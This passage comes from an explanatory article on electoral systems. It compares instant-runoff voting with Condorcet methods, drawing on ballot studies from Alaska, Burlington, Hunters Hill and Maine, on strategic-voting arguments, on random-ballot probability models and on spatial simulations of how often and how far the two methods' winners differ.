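No method can recover honest preferences from dishonest ballots, but that doesn't show that IRV finds the genuine Condorcet winner more often. If voters are honest, a Condorcet method always finds that candidate when one exists, while IRV sometimes doesn't. IRV would do better only if strategic voting under the Condorcet method prevented that candidate from winning more often than the center squeeze does under IRV. Both camps could bury, but only if many voters risked getting their worst result.

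Condorcet advocates can also choose a method that makes burying less useful. In *Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods*, Green-Armytage recommends considering combinations of Condorcet methods with IRV (which he calls the Hare method) when voters have an incentive to act strategically. The four he discusses are identical in three-candidate elections. They prevent B's supporters from gaining in Dennis's example, though they wouldn't have prevented Peltola's from gaining in Alaska. In *A Dodgson-Hare synthesis*, Green-Armytage returns to Charles Dodgson's idea that committees should discuss the question further after a cycle and then let members change their votes. That would give voters harmed by burying a chance to respond, but a city would have to hold another round of voting.

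We have very little evidence about how often people vote strategically under either method. Tideman (2023), in *Choosing among the Variety of proposed Voting Reforms*, favors Condorcet methods but accepts that IRV is rarely open to strategic voting. He also notes that nobody has quantified how the choice of method affects the amount and kind of strategic voting. Dennis (2008) wrote that there was little sign of voters manipulating IRV elections, but a ballot doesn't show whether a voter's first choice is sincere.

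Alaska's election gives limited evidence of how often voters desert their favorite. Palin's supporters would have gotten a result they preferred if 2,582 of them had deserted her for Begich, but too few did, even though a public poll had pointed to the opportunity. Either they didn't know, didn't believe the poll, or weren't willing to abandon her. Others may have already deserted her, but nobody can tell how many of Begich's first preferences came from people who liked Palin best. It was also the state's first IRV election, so voters had little experience to go on. If voters were equally unresponsive to opportunities under a Condorcet method, Begich's pairwise wins would probably hold. But burying might be easier to explain in a campaign message than desertion, so the rates may differ.

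Nearly a third of those voters marked only one of the three candidates, although later-no-harm meant that a second choice could not hurt their first. They must have had other reasons, such as disliking the other two candidates or not knowing how the count worked. Bullet voting alone would therefore not be evidence of strategy under a Condorcet method.

### A trial that could settle it

Recounting more IRV ballots won't show how people would vote under a Condorcet method, because the people who cast them expected an IRV count. Rankings from private organizations that use Condorcet methods aren't enough either, because a ballot that ranks a strong rival last looks the same whether the voter is burying that candidate or sincerely dislikes them.

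A useful trial would need real elections in which the winner takes office. A group of similar cities, unions or student governments could agree to use either IRV or a Condorcet method, assigned by lot. Before each election, researchers would confidentially ask a large sample of voters for their honest rankings and ratings. Afterwards, with permission, they would ask the same people how they had marked their ballots, or match the answers to anonymous ballot records. Comparing the honest rankings with the ballots would show how many people under each method buried a rival, left out a real second choice, or didn't rank their favorite first.

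The trial would have to run for several elections, because parties need time to learn what works and advise their supporters. It should include both minimax and a method that falls back on IRV, since a tactic that elects a voter's favorite under one may elect their last choice under the other. It should focus on races with three strong candidates and published polls. Where one candidate is far ahead, honest and strategic voting would usually elect the same candidate.

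Private organizations would be a sensible place to start, followed by a few cities, an order some defenders of IRV also recommend. The main test would be whether the Condorcet winner in the confidential survey also won the election. If Condorcet methods elected that candidate more often than IRV did, strategic voting would be a poor reason to prefer IRV. If burying or bullet voting made Condorcet methods do worse than IRV, Dennis's prediction would be correct, and the Condorcet winner on IRV ballots would be a poor guide to who would win a Condorcet election.

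## How often the winners differ, and who wins instead

The best evidence so far on how often the choice of method matters comes from ballots that people marked for IRV. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) uses the ballots from 182 American single-winner elections in which nobody had a majority of first preferences. All but one, the 2021 Minneapolis council race, had a Condorcet winner. IRV failed to elect that candidate in two of the other 181 elections (1.1 percent), Burlington in 2009 and Alaska in August 2022. At least 100 more American IRV elections had a majority winner in the first round, where the methods can't disagree. Including those lowers the rate to about 0.7 percent.

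Two cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the 181 elections were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 4 percent.

Studies of other ballots found similar results. In *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, Fox and Bruyns (2025) found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 421 American elections. In *Finding Condorcet*, Stephanopoulos (2024) surveyed the American research, added almost 200 foreign IRV races, and concluded that a Condorcet winner almost always exists and that IRV almost always elects that candidate.

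McCune and Wilson used a larger set, with 325 elections from Australia, 1,128 from Scotland and 401 from the United States, all but 27 of them political. More than 99 percent had a Condorcet winner, but they didn't count how often IRV elected someone else. Most of the Scottish elections filled several seats, which changes how parties nominate and how people vote. Most of the elections had more than three candidates, and McCune and Wilson ran the IRV count until three were left. If IRV eliminated the Condorcet winner before then, their data would not show it.

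These studies use many of the same ballots, so they provide less independent evidence than they seem to. McCune and Wilson credit Stephanopoulos with the first analysis of their Australian ballots, and many of their American elections are also in Graham-Squire and McCune's collection. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical Analysis of Ranked Choice Voting Methods* uses the same ballots too. It covers about 4,000 ranked elections, half of them political, and finds that IRV and Condorcet methods perform best.

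IRV winners fall short of a majority of all ballots much more often than they lose head-to-head to a Condorcet winner. Graham-Squire and McCune found that the winner fell short of a majority in 95 of their 182 elections. This was more common where the rules kept voters from ranking every candidate, happening in 57 of those 72 elections and 38 of the other 110. In a 2010 San Francisco supervisor race, the winner finished with 24.3 percent of all ballots. A Condorcet method would rarely have changed who won, because the IRV winner was also the Condorcet winner in 92 of the 95 cases.

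### Close three-way races

The 1 percent rate is a poor guide to elections with three strong candidates, because many of the 182 races had a leader just short of a majority or a third-placed candidate too weak to beat anyone. Montroll and Begich each had between 28 and 29 percent when three candidates were left, so the rate among races like theirs matters most. Graham-Squire and McCune don't say how many such races there were. If there were 40, the two failures would be 5 percent of them, and if there were 20, 10 percent.

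FairVote's *All RCV Elections in the Bay Area*, an older count from the San Francisco area, comes closer to measuring this. Of the 138 winners it covers, 17 either trailed on first preferences or led by less than five percentage points, and all 17 were Condorcet winners. With so few races, the true rate of disagreement in close contests could still be as high as 16 percent. Some of those races may also have been close between only two candidates, with no strong third.

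The two methods can pick different winners in one election and the same winner when the candidates run again. In November 2022, three months after the special election, Peltola, Palin and Begich ran for a full term, along with a fourth candidate who got less than 2 percent. Palin again led Begich by about 5,000 first preferences, and Peltola again beat Palin in the final round, but this time Peltola was also the Condorcet winner. Graham-Squire and McCune think higher turnout was probably the main reason for her larger vote.

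### Hunters Hill and Moab

IRV also eliminated the Condorcet winner in the 2021 mayoral election in Hunters Hill, a municipality in Sydney. McCune and Wilson describe this election as a center squeeze. They also report that the IRV winner had the lowest Borda score of the last three candidates if a ballot marked for only one candidate gives one point to each of the other two.

Under this scoring, a candidate's total equals the number of ballots, plus the candidate's first places, minus their last places. So the IRV winner in Hunters Hill had the lowest total of first places minus last places. Because the IRV winner also had more first places than the eliminated Condorcet winner, more voters must have ranked the IRV winner last than ranked the Condorcet winner last.

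This is some evidence that the winner was divisive, but the finding depends on how one scores short ballots. If unranked candidates get half a point each, or nothing, the winner no longer has the lowest score. The same measure also gave the lowest score to the winner of a 2015 state election in Lismore, New South Wales, although that candidate was both the IRV and the Condorcet winner.

McCune and Wilson identify another center squeeze in a 2021 city council election in Moab, Utah. That election filled more than one seat, so it isn't among the 182 single-winner elections.

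### A near case in Maine

Maine's Democratic primary for governor in June 2026 had four strong candidates, each with 20 to 27 percent of first preferences. Hannah Pingree won under IRV. According to the Maine Secretary of State (2026), Angus King III, Shenna Bellows and Troy Jackson were eliminated in that order, and Nirav Shah was the runner-up. Pingree was also the Condorcet winner. Rosenman used the cast vote record to compare the top four candidates in pairs.

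| Contest | First-named | Second-named | Ranked neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pingree against Bellows | 44% | 41% | 14% |
| Pingree against Shah | 50% | 39% | 10% |
| Pingree against Jackson | 52% | 33% | 14% |
| Bellows against Shah | 45% | 43% | 12% |
| Bellows against Jackson | 48% | 33% | 19% |
| Shah against Jackson | 50% | 37% | 13% |

Bellows finished fourth in the IRV count but second in the pairwise order. She was eliminated after King's ballots transferred, when she trailed Jackson by 548 votes (47,049 to 47,597). Head-to-head, however, she beat Jackson by 15 points.

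This mattered a few weeks later, when Graham Platner's campaign for the US Senate collapsed and the state party had to find another nominee. Shah, Jackson and Bellows were all leading contenders, and news reports often called Shah the runner-up from the governor's race. He was the runner-up in the IRV count, but more of the same voters had preferred Bellows to Shah than Shah to Bellows.

The two methods nearly produced different winners as well. If roughly 3,000 supporters of Shah and Jackson who ranked Pingree above Bellows had ranked Bellows above Pingree instead, Bellows would have beaten each of her three main rivals head to head. IRV would still have eliminated her at the same point and elected Pingree, because officials would not yet have read those lower choices.

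These ballots contain more information than most. FairVote's *Analyzing Maine’s primary results* reports that 86 percent of voters in this primary ranked more than one candidate. Pingree, Bellows and Jackson had asked their supporters to rank all three at the top. In the Republican primary for governor, where the front-runner, Bobby Charles, told supporters to rank only him, 46 percent of voters ranked more than one. FairVote also reports that every winner in Maine's ranked-choice primaries that month was a Condorcet winner.

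### What random ballots predict

Because real disagreements are so rare, researchers also study artificial elections. The simplest use random ballots, generated under one of two standard models. Under *impartial culture*, each voter picks one of the six possible rankings at random. Under *impartial anonymous culture*, every way of dividing the electorate among the six rankings is equally likely. McCune and Wilson use both models to calculate how often IRV elects a weak candidate. Both models also give the chance that IRV and Condorcet methods disagree.

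Take the second version, with a very large electorate. Let a, b and c be the three candidates' shares of first preferences, with C last. The probability density of any such combination is 120abc. The share of voters who rank A first and C second is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a, and C needs it to be more than ½ − c to beat B. The chance of that is (½ − b)/a. In the same way, C beats A with probability (½ − a)/b. Multiplying these together gives

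120c(½ − a)(½ − b).

Integrating this over all cases in which C is last and neither rival has a majority gives 17/1728. Any of the three candidates could be in C's position, so the methods disagree in 17/576 of all elections, or 3.0 percent. The same calculation gives the rate for closer races.

| Three-candidate elections under impartial anonymous culture | Winners differ |
|---|---|
| All elections | 3.0% |
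| Nobody has a majority of first preferences | 6.7% |
| Every candidate has more than 25% of first preferences | 13.4% |

As each candidate's share approaches a third, the rate rises to 25 percent. The last-placed candidate then needs just over half of the second choices from each rival's supporters, and has a one-half chance of getting them in each group.

Close first preferences alone don't produce so much disagreement. In a large electorate under impartial culture, all three candidates have almost exactly a third of first preferences, yet the winners differ in only about 3.4 percent of elections. Each group's second choices also split almost evenly, so a candidate slightly behind on first preferences seldom gets enough extra second choices to beat both rivals. In the other model, 80 percent of A's supporters might rank C second, which makes it much easier for C to catch up.

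Neither version realistically describes how people vote. Under impartial anonymous culture, one sixteenth of elections have no Condorcet winner, compared with fewer than 1 percent of real elections. Real voters' preferences have more structure than random ballots, and the result depends on that structure.

### Placing voters and candidates in space

Spatial models give each voter and candidate a position on one or more political issues, and voters rank the candidates from nearest to farthest. Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, drew 501 voters and a set of candidates from the same bell-shaped distribution, 10,000 times for each combination in the table. The table shows the share of trials in which IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner.

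| Candidates | One dimension | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.1% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 16.2% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 68.6% | 48.0% | 23.8% |
| 15 | 77.7% | 67.8% | 43.0% |

The rate at which the two winners differ ranges from about 2 percent to more than three quarters, depending only on how many candidates run and how many issues divide the voters. With one issue, three candidates stand on a line, and the outer two can take first preferences from the middle one on both sides. With two or more issues, two rivals can't surround a central candidate, who still gets first preferences from voters in the other directions. Additional rivals can close off those directions, so the rate rises again as more candidates enter. They also add rounds in which IRV can eliminate the Condorcet winner.

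Darlington, who favors minimax, argues that even the lowest rate in the table, one disagreement in 47 elections, would embarrass IRV's supporters. But the high rates have little relevance to public elections, because McCune and colleagues know of no real single-winner IRV election with five or more viable candidates. Long ballots are common, but most candidates on them get few votes.

Even the three-candidate figures probably overstate the rate in ordinary races. The candidates in Darlington's model differ only in their positions on the issues, but real candidates also differ in fame, money and ability. A candidate who is much better known or more widely admired tends to lead on first preferences and to win head-to-head, so the methods agree. The model fits best when three candidates are about equally strong, and the rate then depends heavily on the number of issues. A rate of 15 percent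 is believable if voters see the contest as purely left against right.

### Who the Condorcet winner tends to be

In Darlington's simulations, when the methods elected different candidates, the Condorcet winner was closer to the center of the electorate than the instant-runoff winner in 81 to 98 percent of cases across all his combinations. This is expected when voters rank candidates by distance, especially on a line, where a Condorcet method elects the median voter's favorite.

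How far apart the two winners are matters more for the argument about polarization than how often they differ. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024) measured this in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect* with data from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans. As McCune and colleagues describe the study, it placed each state's voters on a line according to how strongly they identified with a party. In most states, large groups of voters were near both ends. The simulation then picked four voters at random as candidates and ranked all four by their distance from each voter, repeating this 100,000 times for each state. IRV winners were usually much further from the median voter than Condorcet winners were. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz conclude that reformers who worry about polarization should prefer a Condorcet method.

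McCune and colleagues ran similar simulations with a different question from the same survey, one that asks people how liberal or conservative they are. They first assumed complete ballots, then had voters rank only candidates within a certain distance, stay home if no candidate was near them, and misjudge the candidates' positions somewhat. The table gives the winner's average distance from the median voter on a line of length 1.

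| Electorate | Candidates | Condorcet, complete ballots | IRV, complete ballots | Condorcet, with the changes | IRV, with the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two main groups | 3 | 0.124 | 0.144 | 0.175 | 0.192 |
| Two main groups | 4 | 0.101 | 0.142 | 0.173 | 0.183 |
| Three main groups | 3 | 0.110 | 0.122 | 0.146 | 0.151 |
| Three main groups | 4 | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.133 | 0.144 |

With two main groups, four candidates and complete ballots, IRV winners were 41 percent further from the median voter than Condorcet winners. The three changes cut that gap to 6 percent. With three candidates, the gap fell from 16 to 10 percent. It narrowed because both methods elected less moderate candidates than before, and the shift was larger for Condorcet winners.

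Short ballots explain most of this. If voters on the left rank only candidates on the left, and voters on the right rank only candidates on the right, a centrist never gets the second or later choices needed to win head-to-head.

The result depends heavily on why voters stop ranking. When voters in the model left out distant candidates and nothing else changed, the four-candidate gap fell from 41 percent to 3 percent. When they cut their ballots short at random, at about the same overall rate, the gap was still 18 percent. McCune and colleagues say they don't know which version is more realistic. They add that a far-left voter may well rank a distant centrist to keep out someone on the right. In Alaska, Palin urged her supporters to rank only her, and just 36 percent did.

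In one set of four-candidate simulations for Michigan, IRV and Condorcet winners were on average about equally far from the median, but the methods disagreed in roughly 35 percent of elections. IRV elected more candidates who were middle-of-the-road or somewhat liberal, while the Condorcet method elected more who were somewhat conservative. A Michigan voter could therefore care a great deal about which method is used.

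Anyone who cares only about moderation might also consider methods other than these two. With two main groups, four candidates and all three changes, the Borda count or Bucklin voting came closest to the median on average in the District of Columbia and every state except Vermont, where IRV came closest. (Bucklin voting adds second choices to first choices, and then third choices if necessary, until someone has a majority.)

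### How far from the center an IRV winner can be

*Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2025) gives a limit on how extreme an IRV winner can be when voters are spread evenly along a line. On a scale from 0 to 100, if any candidate stands between 16.7 and 83.3, IRV can't elect a candidate outside that range, however many are running.

When voters are evenly spread, a candidate between two others gets a percentage of the vote equal to half the distance between them. Under IRV, a candidate with more than a third of the votes can't be eliminated while three or more candidates remain. Suppose only one candidate inside the range is left. If there are rivals beyond both ends, the nearest rivals on each side are more than 66.7 points apart, so the inside candidate has more than a third of the votes. If all the rivals are beyond the same end, the inside candidate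 has more than half. Either way, that candidate reaches the final round and wins it by being closer to the center.

The range contains two thirds of the voters, though. If Left stands at 18, Center at 50 and Right at 83, they receive 34, 32.5 and 33.5 percent of first preferences. IRV eliminates Center and elects Left by 50.5 to 49.5 percent, while a Condorcet method would elect Center. IRV therefore prevents candidates near the ends from winning if someone more moderate is running, but it can still elect a candidate well away from the middle.

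This protection can disappear when more than one issue divides the voters. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that IRV has no such range when voters are spread evenly over a rectangle, or a box with more dimensions, though it can still have one in an irregularly shaped space. In Darlington's simulations, extra dimensions made IRV more likely to elect the Condorcet winner. The two results are compatible because the proof concerns whether extreme winners are ruled out entirely, while the simulations measure how often IRV elects the Condorcet winner.

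### Whether IRV elects the weakest candidate

IRV never elects the candidate with the fewest first preferences, or one who loses to everyone head-to-head. McCune and Wilson tested other definitions of the weakest candidate, including the one with the fewest first and second choices combined when nobody has a majority of first preferences. On the ballots as cast, IRV elected that candidate in 2 of the 401 American elections, Minneapolis and Moab. McCune and Wilson then filled in the single-choice ballots by assuming that those voters' second choices would have split like those of the same candidate's other voters, which raised the number to 9, or 2.2 percent.

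Another definition is the candidate furthest from the voters on average, which only a spatial model can measure. With voters spread along a line in a bell curve, IRV elected this candidate in 0.2 percent of simulations with complete ballots and 1.4 percent when about a third of voters marked only one name. The figures rose to 2.7 and 21.2 percent when the electorate was polarized, with two issues each splitting voters into two camps.

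Switching to a Condorcet method didn't solve that problem. With complete ballots, it usually did slightly better than IRV, and clearly better only when voters were very polarized. With short ballots, the two methods elected the most distant candidate about equally often. This agrees with McCune and colleagues' work on moderation, although McCune and Wilson had voters shorten their ballots at random. Both studies suggest that a Condorcet method's advantage in a polarized electorate depends on voters ranking candidates outside their own camp.

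### Different candidates might run

All these simulations use the same candidates under both methods, and the ballot studies can include only people who ran under IRV. A moderate who expects a center squeeze may not run or may drop out early. The ballots would then show no disagreement between the methods, even if that person could have beaten every other candidate head-to-head. The 1 percent rate could therefore understate how often a Condorcet method would produce a different winner.

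Candidates might also take different positions under a Condorcet method. If Alaska had used one and polls had shown Begich ahead of both rivals, Peltola and Palin would have had good reason to move closer to him. McCune and colleagues think such moves could have unwelcome effects. If all the candidates take nearly the same positions, voters may be unable to tell them apart and may rank only one, and cycles become more likely. A third or fourth candidate may also see little reason to enter, which would leave a two-candidate race, where IRV and every Condorcet method elect the same person.
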